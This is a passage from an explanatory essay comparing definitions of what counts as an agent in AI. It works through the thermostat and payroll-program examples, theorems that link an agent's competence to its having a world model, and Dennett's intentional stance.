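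Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, defend Newell by reading him as a pragmatist, for whom a concept's reality is inseparable from its practical effects. On this reading, the knowledge level is real in contexts where it helps predict behaviour. This position is easier to defend than Newell's own statements, but it is also harder to distinguish from the view that the level is just a useful way of describing some systems.

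Even if the knowledge level is real, describing a system at that level doesn't determine how many agents it contains. If a central controller moves all four predators, an observer could ascribe the goal of catching the prey to the controller or to each predator. Newell would accept both descriptions, because he allows observers to describe a component of a system as an agent. Stone and Veloso's central-process test relies on the connections between the parts, which a knowledge-level description leaves out.

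## Whether an agent must contain its goals and knowledge

Newell defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to it, so he didn't require any part of the agent to hold that knowledge. Stone and Veloso leave the matter open. When they describe an entity as having goals and domain knowledge, they could mean any of three things:

- Stored inside: some part of the entity holds the goal or the knowledge, as a chess program might hold a file of good openings.
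- Held by the designer: whoever built the entity had the goal and the knowledge, and built it accordingly.
- Ascribed by an observer: someone can predict the entity's behaviour by treating it as having them.

The survey by Stone and Veloso contains support for locating an agent's goals in the agent, in its designers, or in somebody's model of the agent. They write that identical agents share an "internal structure including goals, domain knowledge, and possible actions", which suggests that each agent stores its goals and knowledge. But they also say that the goal of some robots built by Balch and Arkin is to move in formation, although each robot only converts its sensor readings into a weighted sum of motions, so that goal is easiest to find in the designers. Elsewhere they write that agents are "explicitly modeled as having their own goals", which puts the goals in somebody's model of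 the agent.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where its goals and knowledge must be held. Its dial stores a target temperature and its sensor registers the current one, but no part of it stores the fact that heaters warm rooms. If an agent must contain its goals and knowledge, and its domain knowledge must include the effects of its actions, the thermostat isn't an agent. If its designer can hold them instead, it is an agent, because the engineer who wired it knew what heaters do and meant it to control the temperature. It is also an agent if an observer can ascribe goals and knowledge to it, as in Newell's account.

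### Robots that build a pile

Stone and Veloso describe a system that Holland built in 1996 to model ants surrounded by dead nestmates. Occasionally, an ant picks up a dead ant, carries it a short way and drops it. This looks random, but after several hours the bodies are in a few heaps, and eventually in one.

Holland put several identical robots in a small area scattered with pucks. Each robot drove straight ahead, turning at walls, until it was pushing three or more pucks. Then it backed up and turned away, leaving the pucks behind. The robots didn't communicate, but over time they collected all the pucks into a single pile.

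A robot that pushes two pucks straight into a pile is then pushing at least three, so it backs off and leaves its two pucks there. A robot that meets the pile at an angle may carry a puck away. In the long run, the pile gains more pucks than it loses.

None of these robots represents a pile, so if an agent must store its goals internally, building a pile isn't their goal. If the designer can hold the goal instead, it is their goal, because Holland wanted a pile. But nobody designed the ants, so they would lack a goal that the robots copying them have, which is odd for a definition meant to cover animals.

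If goals are what an observer can ascribe, they depend on what the observer is watching. Someone who watches one robot for a minute will predict its moves best by supposing that its goal is to get away from any group of three or more pucks. Supposing that its goal is to build a pile would predict its moves poorly, especially when it takes a puck off the largest heap. But someone who watches the whole area for hours could ascribe the goal of building a pile to the robots as a group, and correctly predict that the pucks will end up in one.

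Stone and Veloso count the robots as agents and call the single pile the "desired result", so they can't be requiring every agent to store the goal its behaviour serves.

### Brooks's case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that much more capable machines could also do without internal models. Robots at the time typically used their sensors to update a symbolic model of the world, used the model to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought researchers avoided the hardest part of the problem by deciding in advance which objects and facts mattered, which left the program a simplified version to solve.

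Brooks instead built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing to action and could work without the layers above it. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander by picking a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third steered it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of its surroundings that could go out of date. Brooks said that the world is its own best model, because the robot could locate obstacles by using its sonar again.

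Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive well than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the harder part of intelligence. He accepted that an observer might describe one of his robots as having a central representation, but said the representation existed only in the observer's description.

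Looking again only helps with things in view. A predator whose prey has gone behind a wall must remember where the prey was or guess where it will come out. So Brooks's robots show only that some competent behaviour needs no explicit model.

### Knowledge as correlation

Rosenschein had by then proposed a way for a machine to have knowledge without storing any sentences. AI researchers usually regarded a machine as knowing a fact if it encoded the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or could derive it from other such sentences. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described the situated-automata approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the states of a machine and the states of its environment over time.

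*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) defines exactly when a variable in a machine carries information about the world. Let x be the variable, such as the position of a switch, and let p be a statement about the world. In world state s, x carries the information that p, written K(x, p), if p is true in every possible state in which x has the same value as in s. The possible states are those that the laws of nature and the construction of the whole system allow.

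Suppose a thermostat's switch can be on only when the room is below 20 degrees. By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, the switch then carries the information that the room is below 20 degrees whenever it is on. This information can't be false, because it has to be true in every state of the world that is possible while the switch is on, and the actual state is always one of these. This rules out one of the two descriptions that Newell's observer couldn't choose between, in which the thermostat aims at 22 degrees and misjudges the temperature.

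However, this leaves no room for error. If the sensor could be faulty, the switch doesn't carry information about the temperature even when the sensor works. Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, developed a version with probabilities to cover imperfect correlations. Using probabilities made it harder to design a machine part by part, because something very likely given one part of a machine may be very unlikely given the other parts.

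A machine can carry a lot of information that nobody wrote into it. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a memory location holds a lower bound on Fred's age. If it holds the number 19, and people can vote at 18 in every possible state of the world, then it also carries the information that Fred can vote. So a machine doesn't have to store the endless consequences that troubled Newell separately.

The information a variable carries also depends on the machine's surroundings. When one of Holland's robots detects three or more pucks, its sensor signal indicates that they are there. If an experimenter had fixed all the pucks along the north wall, the same signal would also indicate that the robot was at the north wall, though nothing inside the robot would be different.

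Rosenschein used this idea to build machines. A designer describes the environment in symbolic rules and lists the conditions that the machine should keep track of. A program called Ruler does the reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates its state within a fixed time. Kaelbling explains in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that the symbolic specification is the designer's, and the agent only carries out the compact computation derived from it. The machine therefore holds the designer's knowledge as correlations rather than as sentences.

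Rosenschein and Kaelbling treat goals in two ways. A static goal is something that the designer built the agent to make true. They regard it as just a specification and call attributing it to the agent "somewhat superfluous". The single pile would be a goal of this kind for Holland's robots. A dynamic goal can change while the agent is running, and they define it through information. The agent has one fixed top-level goal, N, and x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N:

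G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

If N is the condition that the occupants have the temperature they want, and they always set the dial to that temperature, then a dial set to 20 carries the information that a room at 20 degrees would satisfy them, which makes that temperature a dynamic goal of the thermostat. But the definition includes too much. A false statement implies anything, so a machine that carries the information that it isn't raining would have rain as a goal. Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledge the extreme case, in which a contradiction is always a goal, and say only non-trivial goals interest them in practice.

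By this account, Brooks's robots have knowledge too, since their sonar readings carry information about obstacles. This is consistent with Brooks's argument, which was against explicit models. The remaining disagreement is mostly about engineering. Rosenschein and Kaelbling agree that Brooks's layers discourage needless generality, but they think the layers also lead designers to build very specific behaviours instead of parts they can recombine. They prefer one component that gathers information for many purposes.

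Correlation is also very common. Wet pavement may carry the information that it has rained, but nobody thinks pavement is an agent. If knowledge is only correlation, having it does little to distinguish agents from other things.

### The good regulator theorem

The opposite view to Brooks's is that anything that acts well enough must have a model of its environment, whether or not anyone gave it one. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, arguing that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (share the structure of) whatever it regulates. They concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

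The theorem proves much less than this. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) says it shows only that at least one optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count that function as a model, even though it might assign the same action to every state.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to keep a window display dry, and an awning does this in any weather. The simplest perfect policy is to leave the awning out all the time. This policy is a deterministic function of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at the awning.

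### Agents that cope with changes

Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result by requiring more of the agent, which has to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of variables, some of which cause others. A change, which they call a local intervention, fixes or shifts the value of a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the changed environment.

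Their first theorem is about an agent that decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes. Its decisions alone are enough to recover the causal network and the probabilities for all the variables that influence how well it does. The second theorem allows the agent some regret, which is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. The recovered model is then approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it may lack some weak causal links. A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

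The proofs work by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a grocer should throw away an unopened crate of apples if the chance of mould is above one half. We tell the grocer that someone has put mould in a fraction q of the crates. If the chance of mould in the other crates is p, the overall chance is q + (1 − q)p. An optimal grocer who starts throwing crates away when q reaches 0.375 must be acting on a p of 0.2.

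Now we tell the grocer that all the crates have been standing in the damp. If the grocer then switches when q is only about 0.167, p has risen to 0.4, so damp causes mould. If we say instead that someone has given every crate a musty smell, and the grocer still switches at 0.375, the smell isn't a cause of mould. We can learn this without asking the grocer anything about mould.

The theorems need two main assumptions. The best policy must depend on the environment, which rules out cases like the awning. The agent's decision must also have no effect on the other variables that determine its score. This holds for the grocer, because throwing a crate away doesn't change whether it was mouldy, but it fails for a thermostat that warms the room or a predator that changes where the prey can go. Richens and Everitt say this second assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect to be able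 to drop it. The theorems also have exceptions, but only in environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do affect the environment. They vary the goals and keep the environment the same. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
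- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
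- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of this chance, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, an optimal agent for goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of P. If the agent reaches only half the best possible chance of success, the bound is about 0.14. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent with the same n is about 0.006. That is six times P, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all.

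To prove the theorem, Richens and colleagues ask the agent to choose between two bets. For example, a predator might stand on a slippery square where an attempt to move right succeeds with probability 0.7. It must make ten attempts, returning to the square between them. It bets either that at most r attempts will succeed or that more than r will, and its first move commits it to one bet.

When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 0.65 chance of winning, so an optimal predator chooses it. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 0.62 chance, so the predator switches. The switch happens near the median number of successes, and 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. A predator that had to come within 10% of the best possible chance would have to make the same choices, because the wrong bet is much worse in both cases. The proof repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state, and for each one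 it needs only n of these goals, not every possible goal.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals at each depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

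A second theorem exempts short-sighted agents, which only pursue goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any of the transition probabilities. To choose one move well, a predator only has to know which move is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether its two moves have chances of 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.07 and 0.06. So it needs some knowledge of its moves, but not enough to predict what will happen.

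*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, the agent could choose between the two bets by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for a deterministic agent and give a more accurate estimate as n grows.

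The theorem also holds for agents that can't see everything. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, one can still recover the transition probabilities from its first move. Because the goals concern the real states, the agent can move at random after that and win the bet without ever finding out that it won. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

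### What kind of knowledge this is

Engineers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict both observations and actions among the things people call world models. Richens and colleagues mean only an approximation of the transition probabilities. They add that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

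The result is therefore closer to Rosenschein's view of knowledge than to the view that knowledge is a store of sentences. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions. It would contain the transition probabilities only in the sense that someone could work them out from its entries. Richens and colleagues write that the agent "must have learned" its model, but the proof concerns only the finished policy, so it would also apply to a table that a designer wrote by hand.

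The theorem does avoid the problem of the man with the umbrella, whose goals and knowledge Newell's observer had to infer together. Richens and colleagues set the agent's goals themselves, so they only have to infer its knowledge. They contrast this with older theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random, but those beliefs need not have anything to do with its environment. Richens and colleagues recover the real environment's probabilities, within the error bound.

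Brooks could accept the theorem and still refuse to build explicit models. The theorem rules out an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks but whose policy contains no information about how its environment works. It doesn't apply to his robots because they had only a few built-in purposes.

### When knowledge is a separate ingredient

Having goals and actions doesn't imply having knowledge, because an agent can be bad at achieving its goals, and Stone and Veloso's definition allows this. Even a competent agent may need very little knowledge if it has only one goal, which is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to the thermostat, Holland's robots or the simple grid-world predator. A designer can add domain knowledge to these systems or leave it out without changing their goals or actions.

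However, if an agent succeeds at many goals that take many steps, its knowledge of how actions change the environment can be derived from its policy for those goals, so listing that knowledge separately adds nothing. Two such agents in the same environment therefore can't differ much in this knowledge, and it could hardly make them heterogeneous in Stone and Veloso's sense.

Coping with changes to the environment takes more knowledge than this. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together because one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal optimally if it knows how likely each combination of their values is after each action. It doesn't have to know which variable is the cause unless it must also cope when someone interferes with one of them.

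Even when knowledge follows from competence, engineers may build it as a separate part. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond. It tries one design that keeps the predictive model separate from the agent and another that combines them.

The 2025 theorem also has limited relevance to multiagent systems, because it assumes that the transition probabilities never change. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, and if they learn, as Haynes and Sen's predators did, the same move can have different effects later.

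## Definitions based on sensing, autonomy and persistence

Most of the rival definitions that AI researchers proposed in the 1990s require some combination of sensing, acting without step-by-step direction, running over time and communicating. They don't mention domain knowledge. Because the required combination varies, the thermostat and the payroll program are agents by some of these definitions and not by others.

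### Anything that senses and acts

Russell and Norvig's definition is the broadest. In 1995, they defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through "effectors". The fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), keeps the definition but changes "effectors" to "actuators". A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and legs. A program may sense by receiving keyboard input or reading a file, and act by writing a file or displaying something on a screen.

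Almost anything passes this test, because a system qualifies if someone can view it this way. Russell and Norvig write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving the keystrokes "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Their example in 1995 was a clock, which perceives nothing and which they called a "degenerate" agent.

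They demand much more of a rational agent. It always selects the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure scores the states that the environment goes through. A thermostat wired backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is warm, is still an agent because it senses and acts, but it isn't rational if the measure is the comfort of the people in the room.

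Russell and Norvig's main example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other one. If it scores a point for each clean square at each moment, and clean squares stay clean, this behaviour is rational. If it also loses a point for every move, the behaviour is irrational, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. The same program is an agent under both scoring rules.

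A rational agent can still fail. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is flattened by a door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because nothing the person had perceived gave a reason to expect the door.

Russell and Norvig write that what is rational depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions it can perform and what it has perceived so far. Stone and Veloso's goals, domain knowledge and actions correspond closely to the first three. So Stone and Veloso require every agent to have roughly what Russell and Norvig need only to judge how well an agent is doing. A toy robot that turns in a random direction whenever it hears a noise is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, even if nobody has decided what it is supposed to achieve, but it would need a goal to count as one under Stone and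 Veloso's.

### Goals in a complex environment

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, required agents to do more than sense and act. *Artificial life meets entertainment* (Maes, 1995) defined autonomous agents as computational systems that "inhabit some complex, dynamic environment", sense and act autonomously in it, and thereby achieve goals or tasks their designers gave them. According to Revah's summary of her earlier paper, *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes used "autonomous" to mean that an agent operates completely on its own and decides for itself what to do.

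The 1995 definition explicitly allows an agent's goals to come from its designers, which Stone and Veloso leave open. But it doesn't cover animals, which have no designers. Maes's earlier paper (1994) described an agent as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals", which an animal could do.

Maes's definition is hard to apply to simple systems because it doesn't specify how complex the environment must be. A thermostat's environment is certainly dynamic, since the temperature of a room changes with the weather and whenever someone opens a door. Whether it is complex depends on whether we mean the room, with everything that affects its temperature, or only the single number that the thermostat senses. The payroll program raises the same difficulty, since staff come and go but the program deals only with their records. Franklin and Graesser thought it unclear whether the definition excludes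 such a program.

### Why a payroll program might not be an agent

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They compared ten existing definitions and suspected that each author had generalised from the agents he or she had in mind, and they admitted that they had done the same.

They argue that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if we define the terms broadly enough. This happens if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting. Anyone who wants to contrast agents with programs must therefore restrict what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

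Russell and Norvig don't impose such a restriction. Their fourth edition treats file contents as sensory input and writing files as acting, so a payroll program that reads staff records and writes a list of payments is an agent. They can accept this, as they accept that a calculator is an agent. It is an objection only for someone who needs the definition to separate agents from ordinary programs.

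Franklin and Graesser's own definition has five parts. An autonomous agent:

- is in an environment and is part of it;
- senses that environment and acts on it;
- does so over time;
- pursues its own agenda;
- acts so as to affect what it senses in the future.

An agent's "own agenda" includes both the drives that animals have evolved and the goals that someone else has designed into software.

They concede that a payroll program could be said to sense and act, but they don't count it as an agent. It lacks feedback, because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also lacks persistence, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". They think most ordinary programs are ruled out for one or both of these reasons. A program's task doesn't determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document is typically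 not an agent, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes immediately might be.

A thermostat has both feedback and persistence. It turns on the heater and then senses the higher temperature as the room warms up. Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats and bacteria are agents, but treat them as extreme cases, where "strange things sometimes happen".

This causes a problem later in their paper, where they list properties for classifying agents and say that every agent has the first four. One of the four is being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat does simply act in response to the environment, so either it isn't an agent or not every agent is goal-oriented in this sense.

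### A payroll program that reads its own output

Suppose a payroll program starts itself on the last day of each month to deduct tax, which is 20% of everything an employee has earned since January. It works out the total due so far, reads from its earlier output how much it has already deducted, and deducts the difference.

One employee earns $3,000 a month, so the program should deduct $600 each month. In March a clerk enters the employee's pay as $4,500 by mistake, and the program deducts $900. The clerk then corrects the record. In April, the program calculates that $2,400 is due on four months' pay, reads that it has already deducted $2,100, and deducts only $300.

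This program has feedback, because what it deducts in March changes what it reads in April. It uses that reading to correct the total, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A program that did not use its earlier output would have deducted $600 in April and left the employee $300 short.

The payroll program's earlier output seems to be part of its environment, though Franklin and Graesser might call it memory instead. One of their examples of an agent is Sumpy, a program that compresses and backs up files on a Unix computer. They describe Sumpy as living in the file system and sensing it through ordinary commands, such as the one that lists files. If files can be Sumpy's environment, it is hard to see why they can't be the payroll program's too.

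Whether the program is persistent depends on what we include in it. A timer in the computer's operating system usually keeps track of the date. If we count the timer as part of the payroll system, the system runs all month and spends nearly all of that time waiting. If we don't, the program stops after each monthly run until something else starts it. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day would meet an IBM definition that requires "some degree of independence", but they don't answer the question.

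The long gaps between runs don't seem to be a good reason to exclude the payroll program. One part of Sumpy puts it to sleep when the computer is busy, and a battery-powered thermostat might check the temperature once a minute and switch itself off in between. The payroll program's gaps are much longer, but tax is only due monthly, so if it checked every minute, it would almost always find nothing to do.

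Another possible reason to exclude the payroll program is that it needs clerks to enter the records and a bank to make the payments. Before giving their definition, Franklin and Graesser write that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. But this requirement might also exclude the thermostat, which depends on a heater to use its output.

So a programmer could arguably turn a payroll program into an agent under this definition by changing how it starts and which files it reads. This would not trouble Franklin and Graesser much, since they expected their definition to "fail around the edges". Their feedback requirement still identifies something useful, because feedback lets a system correct the results of its own earlier actions. Persistence is less informative, at least in this case, because whether the program persists depends on where we draw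 the system's boundary.

### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, described two notions of agency. By the weak notion, which they considered relatively uncontroversial, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
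- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and doesn't only respond to events.

The strong notion adds concepts that we usually apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Designers need only think of the system in these terms, even if they don't build it that way. This is a weak restriction by itself, since people can describe even a light switch as having beliefs, but a strong agent must also have the four properties above.

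The requirement of social ability would exclude some of Stone and Veloso's agents. In two of their four scenarios, the agents can't communicate. The simple grid-world predator is one such agent, so it is not an agent even by the weak notion, although Stone and Veloso regard a team of these predators as a multiagent system.

Franklin and Graesser wondered what Wooldridge and Jennings would say about a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive communication language. Wooldridge later gave a stricter account of social ability in a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (1999), that would exclude the program. He doesn't count the routine exchange of data between computers as real social ability, which involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals.

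Wooldridge also explained what autonomy adds to ordinary software. Many programs consist of objects, which hold data and can perform operations. An object can keep its data private, but once it makes an operation public, other objects can trigger that operation at any time. If a payroll object has a public operation for paying everyone, any object with access to it can make it pay everyone. An agent in Wooldridge's sense would control whether it made the payments.

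Russell and Norvig instead call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They write that an agent that looks up every action in a table its designer wrote has "no autonomy at all", even though it responds to what it perceives. A simple thermostat is like a table with two rows, one for a cold room and one for a warm room. It therefore has no autonomy in their sense, but it does in Wooldridge's, because it works without anyone's intervention.

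Pro-activeness is hard to build when the environment changes. Wooldridge points out that an ordinary procedure in a program already has a goal, the result its author intends. This works well if nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs. In a changing environment, an agent must notice when its procedure can no longer succeed or its goal no longer makes sense. But if it reconsiders too often, it will never finish anything. Wooldridge compares these two failures to managers who stick with a doomed project and managers who keep switching between projects.

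Wooldridge writes that an obedient program that takes no initiative is "entirely acceptable" for jobs such as payroll processing. This seems right, since an employer has little reason to want a payroll program to take the initiative. It therefore matters less whether such a program counts as an agent.

### Two verdicts on the thermostat

Wooldridge changed his view of the thermostat within about a year. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) described thermostats as situated and autonomous but denied that they are agents, because they can't act flexibly, meaning in a way that is responsive, pro-active and social. They said the same of a small program that shows an icon when new email arrives.

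In the 1999 chapter, Wooldridge used both examples again and called both of them agents. In this version, an agent only has to act autonomously in an environment to meet its design objectives, and flexibility is what makes an agent intelligent. The thermostat is then an agent but not an intelligent one. (Strictly, it may not qualify even so, because Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system and notes that a thermostat usually makes its decisions with electro-mechanical hardware.)

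In both works, the thermostat senses, acts without help and lacks flexibility. The verdicts differ only because Wooldridge moved the requirement of flexibility from "agent" to "intelligent agent". At least some disagreements about what counts as an agent are therefore about how to use the word.

### The definitions compared

The table shows what each definition explicitly requires, except where it says "implied". The last two columns show whether each definition counts two examples as agents: a simple thermostat, and an ordinary payroll program that someone starts each month and that doesn't read its earlier output.

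| Definition | Goals | Knowledge | Sensing | Autonomy | Persistence | Communication | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and Veloso | Yes | Yes | Implied | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Russell and Norvig | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Agent | Agent |
| Maes (1995) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Agent | Not an agent |
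| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Under Stone and Veloso's definition, what counts as an agent depends, as before, on whether an agent's designer can hold its goals and knowledge. If so, the thermostat and the payroll program are both agents. The payroll program's goal is for the company to pay everyone correctly, and its domain knowledge is the pay rules and staff records.

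Stone and Veloso's definition is unusual in requiring knowledge but not autonomy. Their central-process test for counting agents relies on something like autonomy, but from the one-sentence definition alone, a reader could count four centrally controlled predators as four agents.

### Whether researchers need to agree

According to Wooldridge and Jennings, the computer scientist Carl Hewitt said at the Thirteenth International Workshop on Distributed AI that the question of what an agent is embarrasses people who work on agent-based computing, just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers.

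Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of an agreed definition might not matter if many people were building useful applications. But they also worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term, which people would misuse until it confused researchers. Wooldridge later gave "user friendly" as an example of a term that had lost its meaning. People now make similar complaints about the use of "agent" for products built on language models.

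In the 1990s, too, companies would have had a financial reason to call any program an agent if the definition allowed it. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a prediction by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion by 2000. Jennings and colleagues reported fears that excessive hype would lead to a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s.

Russell and Norvig needed a boundary less, since they regarded the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. They distinguished AI from the rest of engineering by how much computing power its systems have and how difficult their decisions are. Both are matters of degree, so calling a calculator an agent doesn't make calculators an important topic in AI.

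Franklin and Graesser quoted with approval Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysis, but still proposed a definition. They hoped to give researchers a shared vocabulary. Their definition covers a broad class of agents, and adding properties picks out narrower classes, such as mobile agents or learning agents. They discussed whether a group of programs that meet to schedule an appointment and then disperse might count as a single agent, and concluded that such questions concern usefulness in communication rather than truth.

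A working definition like Stone and Veloso's partly addresses the worry about noise, because readers can follow the article without waiting for the field to agree on a definition. It helps less when someone wants to combine results from several articles. A method that Wooldridge and Jennings's agents could use to divide a task by negotiating would be useless to predators that can't communicate, even though both papers would call it a method for agents.

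## Treating a system as an agent because it explains the behaviour

The definitions of the 1990s disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because they require different properties. Daniel Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) focused instead on whether an observer can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On this approach, we can treat a thermostat as an agent if doing so helps us predict what it will do.

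### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. One of these, the physical stance, starts from its physical state and applies the laws of nature. Lancaster University's philosophy course page *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of a clockwork clock. By studying its parts, we might work out that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes.

A clock's behaviour is much easier to predict from the design stance, in which we rely on knowing what the clock is for and assume that it works, than from the physical stance. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and we have to go back to the physical stance.

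In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, decide what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. Newell's observer does this. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still expect it to take an undefended queen.

Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system. Dennett thought some computers clearly qualify, and that we can establish this without settling whether they really have beliefs.

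Dennett allows the intentional stance towards a thermostat. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that the goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that all these episodes share and its other behaviour lacks. The goal of getting food unites them. A simple thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because the same mechanism closes the switch every time.

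### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

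McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. Their one modest advantage is that they apply to all thermostats, however they measure the temperature.

He also gave an example from his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he guessed that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Both guesses were sensible, but the cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat had a false belief.

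Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we have its complete code. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and McCarthy noted that simulating it together with its environment might be a billion times too slow.

Describing a system as an agent can be consistent but useless, as in Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. In a passage that Wooldridge and Jennings quote, Shoham treats the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. This description fits everything the switch does, but it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

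Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the light switch, but it makes agency depend partly on what we know. They write that the more we know about a system, the less we need to describe it in terms of beliefs and wants. A machine could therefore stop being an agent because an engineer worked out a simple description of its mechanism, even though the machine itself had not changed.

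### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison of descriptions into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system tends to do what best achieves it.

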